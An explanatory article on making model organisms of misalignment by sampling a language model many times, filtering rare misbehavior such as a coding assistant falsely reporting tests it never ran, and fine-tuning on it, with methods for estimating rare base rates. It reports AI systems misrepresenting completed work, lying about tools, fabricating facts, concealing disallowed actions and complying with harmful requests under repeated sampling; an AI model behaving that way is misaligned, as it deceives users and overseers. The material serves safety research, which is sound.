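# Finding rare misbehavior by sampling a language model many times, and training the model on what is found

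## What the procedure is and why researchers consider it

Misalignment is behavior in an AI system that departs from what its developers and users intend. Researchers who study it often build a model that misbehaves in a known way, so they can observe the misbehavior, look for its causes and test remedies. They call such a model a model organism, after the flies and mice that biologists study in place of harder subjects. One proposed way to make a model organism is to start with a language model that almost never misbehaves, sample thousands or even millions of outputs from it, and train it further on the few that show the misbehavior.

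In an invented example, a coding assistant edits programs, runs their tests and reports back to the user. In 1 of every 100,000 outputs, it reports running tests that it never ran. To study an assistant that does this routinely, a researcher decides to collect 200 such reports from this one and train it on them. The case is harmless, and the reports are easy to check against the log of commands, which shows whether any test ran. The assistant is the target model, and an output with the false claim is a hit. The base rate, 1 in 100,000 here, is the probability that a single output shows the behavior, for stated prompts, sampling settings and method of judging.

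### How one prompt gives many outputs

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the model draws one token at random, in proportion to those probabilities, and appends it to the text. The model then computes new probabilities for the next position, and the process repeats until the output ends. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) write this as yₖ ~ p( · | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), which means that the token at position k is drawn from a distribution that depends on the prompt x and every earlier token in the output.

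Multiplying the token probabilities gives the probability of the whole output. If an output needs one token with a chance of 1 in 10 and two with a chance of 1 in 100, and its other tokens are nearly certain, it appears in about 1 in 100,000 samples. Most behaviors can be worded in many ways ("all tests pass", "I ran the suite and it is green"), and the base rate is the sum of the probabilities of all of them. There are too many possible outputs to find that sum by listing them. Yang and colleagues count about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token outputs for GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, which has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

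Temperature is a setting that controls how likely the model is to produce unlikely tokens. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. If there are only two possible tokens, one at 99% and the other at 1%, the unlikely token drops to about 1 in 10,000 at T = 0.5 and rises to about 1 in 11 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token and so returns the same output every time. A base rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the temperature is reported with it.

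Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it takes only one greedy answer per request. They put 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When sampled 10,000 times per request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. Part of that gap may come from errors by the judge, since one false alarm in 10,000 verdicts is enough to count a request as harmfully answered. The prompts were the same in both conditions, whereas jailbreaking involves searching for a prompt that brings out the misbehavior.

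### The four steps

The procedure adapts rejection sampling, a routine method for improving models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on how developers refine a language model after its initial training, describes the method. Developers generate several outputs for each prompt, score them with a reward model (a model that predicts which outputs people would prefer), and train on the best. Successful implementations have used 10 to 30 or more outputs per prompt. A researcher looking for a rare misbehavior uses the same process to select bad outputs instead, and needs far more samples.

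1. Choose prompts. For the coding assistant these are ordinary requests to fix or extend a program. The base rate belongs to the prompts as much as to the model. Requests that come with a slow or broken test suite would probably yield more false claims, but the researcher would then be studying what the assistant does with broken test suites.
2. Sample. The researcher draws outputs at a fixed temperature. At a base rate of p, one hit takes 1/p draws on average, so 200 hits at 1 in 100,000 take about 20 million outputs.
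3. Filter. A judge, which may be a program, another model or a person, decides for each output whether it shows the behavior, and a rule turns the verdicts into a training set. The outputs that the filter keeps are the harvest. It holds the hits that the judge recognized, together with any false positives.
4. Fine-tune. Supervised fine-tuning is further training that raises the probability of given example outputs. For every token of an example, the training software computes −log p(yₖ | x, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁), adds up these values, and adjusts the model's weights so that the sum shrinks.

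The fine-tuning step uses only the outputs that contain a false claim. It leaves out the nearly 20 million others because this kind of training gives the model examples to imitate, not examples to avoid. The researcher can then sample from the newly trained model and train it on the false claims found there. Repeating these steps is called expert iteration.

Lambert pairs each training set that the reward model selected with one selected at random, to test whether the selection had any effect. A similar control for the coding assistant would be to train a second copy on 200 ordinary reports. Fine-tuning on anything changes a model somewhat, so the researcher needs to compare the two copies to isolate the effect of the false claims.

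### Best-of-n and threshold filtering

When hits are rare, the filtering rule greatly affects how many draws are needed to collect them. Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, while threshold filtering keeps every output whose score passes a fixed bar. Suppose a researcher draws a million outputs for one prompt at a base rate of 1 in 100,000, which gives ten expected hits. Best-of-n, with n at one million, keeps only one of the ten, while a threshold keeps them all if the judge makes no mistakes. Collecting 200 hits this way would take 200 prompts and 200 million draws with best-of-n, compared with 20 million draws with a threshold.

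A smaller n causes a different problem, because best-of-n returns one output per prompt even if none of that prompt's outputs contains the false claim. If a researcher spreads the same million draws over 1,000 prompts, with 1,000 draws for each, best-of-n returns 1,000 outputs, of which about ten contain the false claim. The other 990 are honest reports that scored highest in their group. Lambert describes another rule, which takes the top K outputs across all prompts. It has the same problem once K exceeds the number of outputs that contain the false claim. With K set to 200 in this example, about 190 of the selected outputs would be honest. With a threshold, a search that finds little returns few outputs, so the researcher can tell.

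Best-of-n is still useful. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a post by Anthropic researchers arguing for this kind of work, recommends it as a quick approximation to reinforcement learning for people without much computing power. It also lists supervised learning on high-reward samples among the alternatives, which is a simple version of the filtering and fine-tuning steps.

Terminology varies between papers. Threshold filtering is often called rejection sampling, after a much older technique in statistics. Lambert uses that name for selecting the top-scoring outputs and fine-tuning on them, and uses "best-of-n" for selection with no training afterwards. Two papers that both report rejection sampling may therefore have collected quite different sets of outputs.

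### Why not write the examples by hand

A person could write 200 false test reports in a few days, and another language model could write them in minutes. Drawing twenty million samples from the model being trained takes much more compute, but it produces on-policy data, meaning examples that the model wrote itself under the prompts it will be trained on. Off-policy data comes from another model, from a person, or from the same model under a different prompt.

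That last source is the tempting shortcut. A researcher could instruct the assistant to claim tests it never ran, collect 200 compliant outputs in an afternoon, and delete the instruction before training. The words would be the assistant's own, but it would hardly ever have written them in response to the plain request. (In reinforcement learning, where the term comes from, data is on-policy only if the most recent version of the model produced it. By that standard even a harvest qualifies only for the first update, after which the model has already changed. Lambert notes that people who work on preference data use the word more loosely.)

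One argument for sampling the target model so many times is that models differ in how they write, so a model trained on examples from elsewhere learns their phrasing along with the behavior. Examples sampled from the target model itself should differ less from its normal output, apart from the false claim. A tool that detects the resulting model organism is then less likely to be detecting borrowed style.

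The other argument is that the result might reveal something about the model. Harvested false reports show where the failure actually occurs, perhaps after a test run has timed out or at the end of a long session, while a handwritten one shows only how the researcher imagines it. If a little fine-tuning on the harvested reports makes the behavior common, the researcher may suspect a latent tendency, meaning a disposition that the model already had but rarely showed. The opposing worry is that a filter can find almost anything given enough samples, so the behavior may come from the filter's selection rather than from such a tendency.

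How much either argument counts depends on what the model organism is for. *Three types of model organism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates three purposes:

| Type | Purpose | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | Test safety techniques against the hardest version of a problem | A model that hides a capability until it receives a password |
| Natural | Show that a realistic training process can produce a failure | Broad misalignment after fine-tuning on a narrow task |
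| Constructed | Build the feared kind of model directly, to learn how it behaves | A model that researchers train to scheme |

For a worst-case model organism, the origin of the examples matters little unless it makes the model harder to catch. Handwritten reports are good enough if they produce an assistant that defeats the detector. The sampling procedure gives a constructed model organism, because its filter selects directly for the property under study. No developer would knowingly filter for false test reports, so the result isn't a natural model organism, but the examples do come from a model's behavior after ordinary training. The border between constructed and worst-case model organisms is blurry. A commenter on the post objected that both come from optimizing for the property of interest. The reply was that a constructed one has to resemble the real case but need not be difficult,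 while a worst-case one has to be difficult but need not resemble the real case.

It is hard to establish that a model organism resembles the dangerous models researchers want to learn about. A biologist can compare results in mice with results in people. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* points out that alignment researchers have no such comparison, because the dangerous models do not exist yet. On-policy data ties the model organism more closely to a present model, but this is weaker assurance than a comparison with the future models would give.

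*Model Organisms of Misalignment* proposes judging how far away a failure is by how much unrealistic steering it takes to produce. At the bottom of its scale, a model can do the undesirable thing after being explicitly trained or prompted to do it. Higher up, the behavior appears under special circumstances, then under normal training, and at the top it appears even though the developers trained against it. The fine-tuned assistant sits at the bottom, because the researcher trained it to make false claims. The 200 reports sit higher, because the assistant produced them after normal training and without being asked, so a researcher who publishes only the fine-tuned model leaves out the more informative half of the work.

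### What researchers have carried out so far

Researchers have published work on every step of the procedure, mostly in separate studies. Some have sampled and judged a million or more outputs without training on the misbehavior they found. Angell and colleagues drew about 3.1 million outputs from each of their models, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes sampling 100 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In *Honesty to Subterfuge* (2024), McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues carried out the whole sequence, from sampling to fine-tuning on selected misbehavior, at a small scale, with at most 342 examples in each training set.

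Other papers study training on a model's own outputs without searching for rare ones. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) trained successive models on their predecessors' outputs, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned model organisms on outputs that a reward model selected.

*PosteriorBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that try to produce rare outputs efficiently, is the closest to a full run in the millions. It sampled 50 million responses from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, for each of 20 prompts, and labelled the resulting billion responses for seven behaviors, such as containing a profane word or a Chinese character. One baseline uses rejection sampling to find responses with the behavior and then fine-tunes the original model on them, and no earlier training method beat it. So the procedure works on surface features that a simple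 program can detect. But the benchmark was designed to compare samplers, and including a Chinese character is very different from making a false report about tests. Nobody appears to have published a run that samples millions of outputs to find a rare form of misalignment and then fine-tunes the model on those examples to make a model organism.

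## What a base rate is and how low the measured ones are

The base rate for a single prompt x is the probability

p(x) = P[J(x, y) = 1],

where y is an output that the model produces for x under fixed sampling settings, and J is the judge, which returns 1 if the output shows the behavior and 0 if it doesn't. Angell and colleagues call this number the query-risk, and *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* uses the name elicitation probability. One model has a separate base rate for every combination of prompt, settings and judge, and the differences can be enormous.

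### Sampling settings

Suppose the coding assistant ends each report with one word about the tests. On a task where it ran none, it gives "skipped" a probability of 97%, "none" 2.999% and "passed" 0.001%. At temperature 1, the false claim "passed" appears in 1 of every 100,000 reports. At temperature 2 the rate rises to about 1 in 370, and at temperature 0.5 it falls to about 1 in 9 billion, so a million samples at 0.5 would almost certainly contain no false claims. In a longer report, high temperatures also make all the other words more erratic.

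Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before they draw one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share, such as 95%. In the example, top-k with k = 2 removes "passed". Top-p at 95% does the same, because "skipped" alone reaches that share. The base rate is then exactly zero, so no number of samples will produce a hit, even though the model's weights haven't changed. If the output is longer and the claim can be worded in many ways, the rate is zero only when the cutoff blocks all of them.

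A safety-trained model can behave differently when only its settings change. Huang and colleagues (2023), cited by Angell and colleagues, got models to answer harmful requests just by searching over decoding settings. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference* (2026) points out that people and automated agents often query models repeatedly under varying settings, so a rate measured under one configuration may not apply to another.

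For a model that uses tools, the measured rate also depends on the tools. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to predict how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in ChatGPT by having it answer conversations saved from an earlier model. One behavior they measured was calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic through its browser tool and acts as if it had searched the web. They found 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns in the simulation and 35.2 in the live product. They attributed this 21-fold gap mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the live one.

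### The judge

A judge that scores outputs on a scale needs a cutoff. Angell and colleagues used a model trained to grade answers to harmful requests, which gives each answer one of five scores from 0 to 1. They counted an answer as harmful if it scored 0.75 or above. A cutoff of 0.5 would have given the same or a higher rate for the same outputs. The judge's mistakes also affect the measured rate, and when the behavior is very rare, they can outnumber the outputs it correctly flags.

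The rate can also depend on how much of the output the judge sees. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, and had five OpenAI models each write a new final answer to every one. They compared the resulting rates of misbehavior with rates from real use, using a judge that could read the model's reasoning and one that couldn't. Hiding the reasoning raised the average error only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0, but the error grew roughly threefold for concealed uncertainty, where a model sounds surer than its reasoning warrants. A judge that can't read the reasoning has little evidence of this, because the answer may look normal.

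### One prompt or many

Researchers often report the average of p(x) over a whole set of prompts, which doesn't show how the hits are distributed among the prompts. For example, two sets of 10,000 prompts for the coding assistant could both have an average base rate of 1 in 100,000. In the first set, one prompt produces a false test report in 10% of outputs, and the other 9,999 never do. In the second, every prompt produces a false test report in 1 of every 100,000 outputs.

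*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* defines three measures of misbehavior across a set of prompts. Worst-query risk is the highest misbehavior rate of any prompt in the set. Behavior frequency is the share of prompts whose rate exceeds a chosen threshold. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one instance of misbehavior when the model answers each prompt once.

| | One bad prompt | All prompts slightly bad |
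|---|---|---|
| Average base rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Worst-query risk | 10% | 0.001% |
| Behavior frequency, threshold 1% | 1 in 10,000 prompts | 0 |
| Aggregate risk | 10% | 9.5% |
| Expected hits from 2,000 outputs per prompt | 200, all from one prompt | 200, from about 198 prompts |

The last row matters most for building a model organism. Either set yields 200 hits from 20 million outputs, but the hits from the first set would all be reports on the same programming task. A model trained on them might learn something about that task but little about false test reports in general. A researcher who knew which prompt to use could also have collected those 200 reports with 2,000 draws instead of 20 million.

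A search that covers fewer prompts can also mislead, because it may miss the bad prompt. If a researcher picks 100 of the 10,000 prompts at random and samples each one 10,000 times, the first set gives a 99% chance of leaving out the bad prompt and finding no hits in a million outputs. The same search on the second set gives about ten hits.

Real prompt sets usually fall between these extremes. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* found that many of its queries had small but nonzero rates, often below 1%. Even so, much of the risk often came from the queries with the highest rates.

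### When a search finds nothing

If a misbehavior has base rate p, the chance that n independent samples all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, 100,000 samples give a 63% chance of seeing the misbehavior at least once, and reaching 95% takes about 300,000.

The chance of at least one hit is easy to confuse with the average number of hits, np. Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and treat this as at least one harmful output every day. The model would average one a day, but some days would have several and about 37% would have none.

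The same formula gives an upper bound on the base rate when a search finds no hits. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. McKee-Reid and colleagues recorded no hits in 10,000 trials of gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, so the upper bound on its base rate is about 3 in 10,000. A behavior at that rate would still appear about 300 times in a million outputs.

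Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, started with harmful requests that Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, had refused 100 times out of 100. They then drew 100,000 outputs for each request and divided the requests by whether the model had complied even once. The first 100 samples could not separate these two groups, because 100 refusals out of 100 are compatible with a compliance rate as high as 3%.

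A handful of hits also leaves the rate uncertain. Ten hits in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 18 in 10,000. With a single hit in 10,000, the interval runs from about 1 in 400,000 to 1 in 1,800. A researcher who assumes a rate of 1 in 10,000 from that one hit could need about 40 times as many samples as planned to collect more examples.

The scope of the bound depends on how the researcher drew the samples. Ten thousand outputs for one prompt give a bound for that prompt only, while one output for each of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts gives a bound on the average over prompts. Sheahan and Carroll measured an average over conversations. They note that with 100,000 conversations, a behavior needs a true rate of about 0.003% to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once. Each model answered each conversation only once, so a conversation with a 10% failure rate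 could be among the 100,000 and show no failure.

### The same request 10,000 times

Angell and colleagues took the first approach, using requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. One request asks how to write an email that tricks people into revealing bank details. The table gives, for each model, the share of the 313 requests that received at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 samples at temperature 1 |
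|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These percentages count the requests that got at least one harmful answer, whether 1 or 5,000 of the 10,000 answers were harmful, so they are not base rates. For Llama-3.1-8B, the observed average must be at least about 7 in 100,000 outputs, which is what it would be if each affected request got only one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of requests never got a harmful answer, but by the rule of three each of them could still have a rate of up to 3 in 10,000.

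The two columns differ in decoding method as well as number of samples. The left one uses greedy decoding, under which every request has a base rate of either 0 or 1, and the right one uses temperature 1. Some of the increase would therefore appear with a single sample at temperature 1, but most of it has to come from repeated sampling, at least for requests whose rate is well below 1%.

The number of samples can change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples.

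Rewording a request slightly can change the rate even more. The researchers had Grok-3 write 25 paraphrases of each request, without asking it to get around the safety training. Grok-3 refused four requests on biosecurity grounds, which left 309. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the worst paraphrase raised the estimated rate from about 1 in a million to 19% for Phi-4, and from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers estimated these rates by importance sampling, which reweights outputs from a version of the model that complies more readily, so the very low rates are not direct counts.

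They checked the pattern by ordinary sampling on 100 requests, with 100 outputs for each wording. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst paraphrases. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%. Since the comparison uses the worst of 25 paraphrases, a typical paraphrase would presumably make less difference. But a researcher who measures only one wording learns little about how the model responds to other phrasings of the same request.

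The prompt usually also includes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer puts ahead of the conversation and the user never sees. Anthropic (2026) reports in the system card for its model Claude Mythos 5.1 that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat product, claude.ai, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. A base rate measured without the system prompt may therefore be wrong for the product.

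### Misbehavior that nobody asked for

The counts above show how often a model complies when a user asks for something harmful. In the coding assistant's case, the user makes an ordinary request and the assistant responds with a false report. There is no reason to expect these two kinds of failure to have similar rates. Training on examples of the first kind would also produce a model that complies with harmful requests, which is of little use for studying one that deceives its users.

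Angell and colleagues come closer with a second experiment on harmless prompts. They measured hallucination (making up facts) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 20 questions for each. One question is about the mating habits of the Pacific Tree Octopus, which doesn't exist. Sycophancy was much rarer than hallucination in both models. But the researchers deliberately chose questions that lead the model toward the failure. They write that typical harmless prompts have a negligible probability of producing either one, so brute-force checks would have required too many samples.

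The most detailed published rates from ordinary use come from Williams and colleagues at OpenAI. They had a version of GPT-5 read de-identified ChatGPT conversations, including the answering model's reasoning, and label the last answer in each. For GPT-5.4 they report these rates, among others:

| Behavior | Per 100,000 turns | Roughly 1 in |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricating facts | 322.3 | 310 |
| Misrepresenting whether work is complete | 259.1 | 390 |
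| Concealing uncertainty | 246.8 | 410 |
| Lying about tools | 206.8 | 480 |
| Calculator hacking | 35.2 | 2,800 |
| Claiming real-world experiences | 34.5 | 2,900 |
| Claiming to work in the background | 8.3 | 12,000 |

Two of these behaviors, misrepresenting completed work and lying about tools, are close relatives of the false test report. Both are about 200 times as common as the 1 in 100,000 in the invented example. Among turns in which the model actually has a task to finish or a tool to use, they are presumably more common still, since the average includes every conversation in the sample. A researcher who wants failures like these may need hundreds of samples per hit, and not hundreds of thousands. (The data leave out Codex, OpenAI's coding product, so they can't settle how often a coding assistant makes such claims.)

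The rates vary from one model to the next. Lying about tools occurred 65.0 times per 100,000 turns with GPT-5.2 and about three times as often with GPT-5.4, while confirmation hacking fell from 45.0 to 17.6. Rates also drifted while a single model was in service, and for the median category this drift was larger than the change between successive models. Williams and colleagues caution that OpenAI was making changes during those periods, including updates to system prompts.

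There is much less evidence about rarer and more serious misbehavior. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 turns in their study of GPT-5.4 and assumed that their audit would detect any new kind of misbehavior that occurred at least ten times. On that assumption, they could rule out only new kinds with rates above about 0.003%. They say that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would be unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

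Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* (2026) reports on behavior closer to scheming. In internal testing, earlier versions of the model took actions that they appeared to recognize as disallowed, and then tried to conceal them, in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. This figure is an upper bound of 1 in 100,000. OpenAI has monitored its internal use of coding agents for five months. According to the technology news site SecurityBrief (2026), tens of millions of runs produced no alerts at the highest severity level and about 1,000 at the moderate level, many of them from deliberate tests. By the rule of three, no cases in 10 million runs would put the rate at no more than 3 in 10 million. That bound holds only if the monitor catches every case, and the highest level is meant for coherent scheming, which a model would have reason to hide.

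All of these figures come from developers measuring their own models. The ChatGPT rates are based on one answer per conversation, so they can't show whether GPT-5.4 lies about its tools nearly every time in a few conversations or very occasionally in a great many. Finding out would require regenerating the same ordinary conversations thousands of times each, and nobody appears to have published such a measurement.

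## Estimating a rare output's probability for one prompt

To estimate how often a model answers one prompt with a false test report, a researcher can sample n responses, count the false reports, or hits, and divide by n. On average this estimate equals the base rate p, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/n). The relative error is the standard deviation divided by p. For a rare behavior it is very close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of hits, so precision depends only on the number of hits. A relative error of 10% requires 100 hits, which means ten million samples at a base rate of 1 in 100,000. Halving the error to 5% requires forty million.

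A researcher who collects 200 hits from one prompt therefore learns its base rate to within about 7% without extra sampling. But the estimate is most useful beforehand, for deciding which prompts are worth sampling. Several methods are designed to estimate the rate from far fewer samples.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws outputs from a proposal model, which produces the behavior more often than the target model does, and then corrects for the difference between the two models. The proposal model is usually a variant of the target model.

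Let P(y) be the probability that the target model writes output y, Q(y) the probability that the proposal writes it, and J(y) the judge's verdict, 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. The base rate is a sum over all possible outputs:

p = Σ P(y) J(y)

Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(y) changes nothing:

p = Σ Q(y) · [P(y)/Q(y)] · J(y)

The right-hand side is now an average over outputs drawn from the proposal. The ratio w(y) = P(y)/Q(y) is the output's weight. If the proposal writes an output 1,000 times as often as the target does, that output counts for a thousandth of a hit. So the researcher draws n outputs from the proposal, adds up the weights of the hits, and divides by n:

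p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) J(yᵢ)

Each term in this sum has an expected value of p, so their average does too for any n, which makes it an unbiased estimate of p. Unbiasedness does not determine how far a single estimate may fall from p.

Suppose the coding assistant's report can end in only three ways. The table gives the target's probabilities and those of two possible proposals.

| Last word | Target | Proposal A | Weight under A | Proposal B | Weight under B |
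|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "skipped" (honest) | 0.99999 | 0.5 | not needed | 0.5 | not needed |
| "passed" (false) | 0.000008 | 0.4 | 0.00002 | 0.4999 | 0.000016 |
| "green" (false) | 0.000002 | 0.1 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.02 |

Under proposal A, half of all outputs are hits and each hit has a weight of 0.00002, so the estimate averages 0.00001, the correct base rate. Only the number of hits varies from run to run. The relative error is 10% with 100 samples, while plain counting needs ten million samples to reach the same error.

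Proposal B produces just as many hits, but it writes "green" only once in 10,000 outputs. A run of 100 samples has a 99% chance of containing no "green", and the estimate is then around 0.000008, which is 20% too low. In the remaining 1% of runs, a single "green" adds 0.02/100 to the estimate and makes it about 20 times too high. The average over many runs is still correct, but getting the relative error down to 10% now takes about 40,000 samples. In a typical run all the hits have the same weight, so the researcher sees no sign that the estimate is too low.

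Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. They split the variance of the estimate into two parts, which, relative to p², come to

(1/n) · [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are hits, and χ² measures how far its mix of hits departs from the target's mix. Proposal A has r = 0.5 and χ² = 0, which gives 1/n. Proposal B has the same r but a χ² of about 200, which gives 400/n. Making the behavior more common raises r but does not reduce χ². Yang and colleagues warn that χ² is hard to measure from samples, because the proposal seldom writes the outputs that contribute most to it.

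If proposal B never wrote "green", the estimate would settle at 0.000008 no matter how many samples the researcher drew. The two models must therefore share support, meaning that the proposal must give some probability to every hit the target can produce. A language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, but a top-k or top-p cutoff on the proposal can set some of them to zero.

The ideal proposal produces only hits, in the same proportions as the target, so it outputs "passed" 80% of the time and "green" 20%. Both weights are then exactly 0.00001, and a single sample gives the right answer. In general, the ideal proposal is Q(y) = P(y)J(y)/p, which a researcher can't write down without already knowing p.

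Real outputs have hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the weight is the product of the two models' probability ratios at every token. If the ratio is 1.01 at each token, a 500-token output has a weight of about 145. If the ratio is 0.99, the weight is about 1/150. If both outputs were hits, the first would count about 22,000 times as much as the second, even though their ratios differ by only 0.02 per token. The whole estimate may therefore depend on one or two outputs.

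### Keeping the proposal close to the target

Angell and colleagues limit the weights in two ways. One is to draw each token from the mixture (1 − a)·Q + a·P, where a is a number between 0 and 1. Any a above zero guarantees shared support and caps the ratio at each token at 1/a.

The other device is switching, in which the proposal generates the first t tokens and the target generates the rest. Since the later tokens are sampled from the target itself, their probability ratios are all 1, and the weight depends only on the first t tokens. Switching suits harmful requests, where the first few words of the response often determine whether the model refuses. It would probably help less with a false test report at the end of a long session.

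That leaves three settings to choose: a, t, and how strongly the variant leans toward the behavior. Angell and colleagues choose them with the cross-entropy method. They draw outputs under randomly chosen settings, let the judge mark the hits, and give each hit its importance weight. They then pick the setting that minimizes

−(1/k) Σ w(yᵢ) J(yᵢ) log Q(yᵢ)

where k is the number of outputs drawn. The chosen proposal is the one that gives high probability to the hits that the target itself is most likely to write, which makes it the closest available approximation to the ideal. They did this on a tenth of their requests and used the winning setting for all of them.

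With 1,000 samples per request, the estimates mostly agreed with brute-force counts from 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues report matching brute force with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, plain counting with 500 samples would return zero 95% of the time. On the harmless prompts that tested for sycophancy and hallucination, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain counting at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was rarer than hallucination.

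The brute-force counts are a weak check on low rates, because 10,000 outputs may contain only a single hit. Angell and colleagues also left out requests with no hits in the brute-force run, so the comparison includes the rarest cases only if they happened to produce a hit. The agreement between the estimates and the counts is good evidence for rates of 1 in 1,000 and above, but much weaker evidence around 1 in 10,000. Their tables include estimates as low as 5 in a trillion, too low to confirm by counting.

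Yang and colleagues tested importance sampling on rarer events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They used more than 300 events, with probabilities down to 1 in a billion, on GPT-2 Small and a version of Google's Gemma-2 with about 2.6 billion parameters. One family of events concerned whether particular tokens appeared in the output. For those with probabilities between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the researchers' estimator was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain counting, including the computation used to build the proposal.

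Precision was modest, though. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million on GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of repeated runs fell within an average of 1.2 orders of magnitude of the true probability, or a factor of about 16. That can be enough to decide whether a search is practical. The presence of a token is much easier to define than a false report, so these results don't show how well the method would work on misalignment.

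### Extrapolating from a more prone variant

Pernice and Aranguri also use a variant on which the behavior is common, but they do without weights. Their method, Logit Path Extrapolation, builds a series of models between the variant and the target, measures the behavior where it is frequent, and extends the trend to the target. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before the software turns scores into probabilities. At every token, the in-between model uses

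α · (target's logits) + (1 − α) · (variant's logits)

so that α = 0 is the variant and α = 1 is the target. The researchers found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as α rises, as long as the rate is below about 50%.

A one-word example shows why this might happen. Suppose the assistant chooses only between "skipped" and "passed". The target picks "passed" once in 100,000 times, and the variant picks it half the time. Interpolating the logits makes the odds of "passed" equal to 10^(−5α). The rate is 9.1% at α = 0.2 and 0.99% at α = 0.4, and a few thousand samples are enough to measure both well. Extending a straight line through the logarithms of these two rates to α = 1 gives an estimate of 1.3 in 100,000, close to the target's true rate of 1 in 100,000. Longer outputs are not guaranteed to follow such a line, and Pernice and Aranguri present it as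 an empirical regularity that may break in other settings.

Their procedure starts at α = 0.95 and moves down in steps of 0.05, drawing 10 outputs at each step, until at least half of the outputs at a step comply with the request. It then works back toward 1, drawing between 13 and 100 outputs at each step, and stops at the first step with no compliant output. It fits a line to the logarithms of the nonzero rates to get the estimate. If fewer than two steps have a nonzero rate, the procedure returns a default of 1 in a million, which happened for fewer than 1 in 100 prompts.

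Logit Path Extrapolation was tested on the requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to distinguish requests with at least one compliant output in 100,000 from those with none. Each method was scored by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen request from the first group above one from the second. Logit Path Extrapolation reached the same score as plain counting with up to 30 times fewer outputs.

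This test measures how well a method ranks prompts, so multiplying all its estimates by ten would not change its AUROC. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier prompts, and the accuracy of the estimated rates is less certain. Ranking may be enough for a researcher choosing which prompts to sample.

Importance sampling did worse in the same test. However, Pernice and Aranguri used the variant itself as the proposal, without the mixing, switching and selection that Angell and colleagues rely on. The result shows that an untuned proposal hurts performance, but it doesn't show which method is better when both are well tuned.

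A reader of the post raised a more basic problem: the variant may misbehave differently from the target. In the reader's example, the behavior is insulting the user. The target says "numbskull" once in a million outputs and "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the variant says "numbskull" often and "buffoon" almost never. Moving from the variant to the target, the researcher sees "numbskull" become steadily rarer and extrapolates to an insult rate of 1 in a million, but the true rate is 11 in a million because the target also says "buffoon".

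The reader proposed capping how much the variant can raise any token's probability relative to the target. With a cap of 2, a token with probability 0.001 under the target can have a probability of at most 0.002 under the variant. The product of the caps on an output's tokens then limits how much more likely any behavior can become. Over 100 tokens, a constant cap of 2 allows a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, so the reader suggested varying the cap and switching to the target once the product reaches a set limit.

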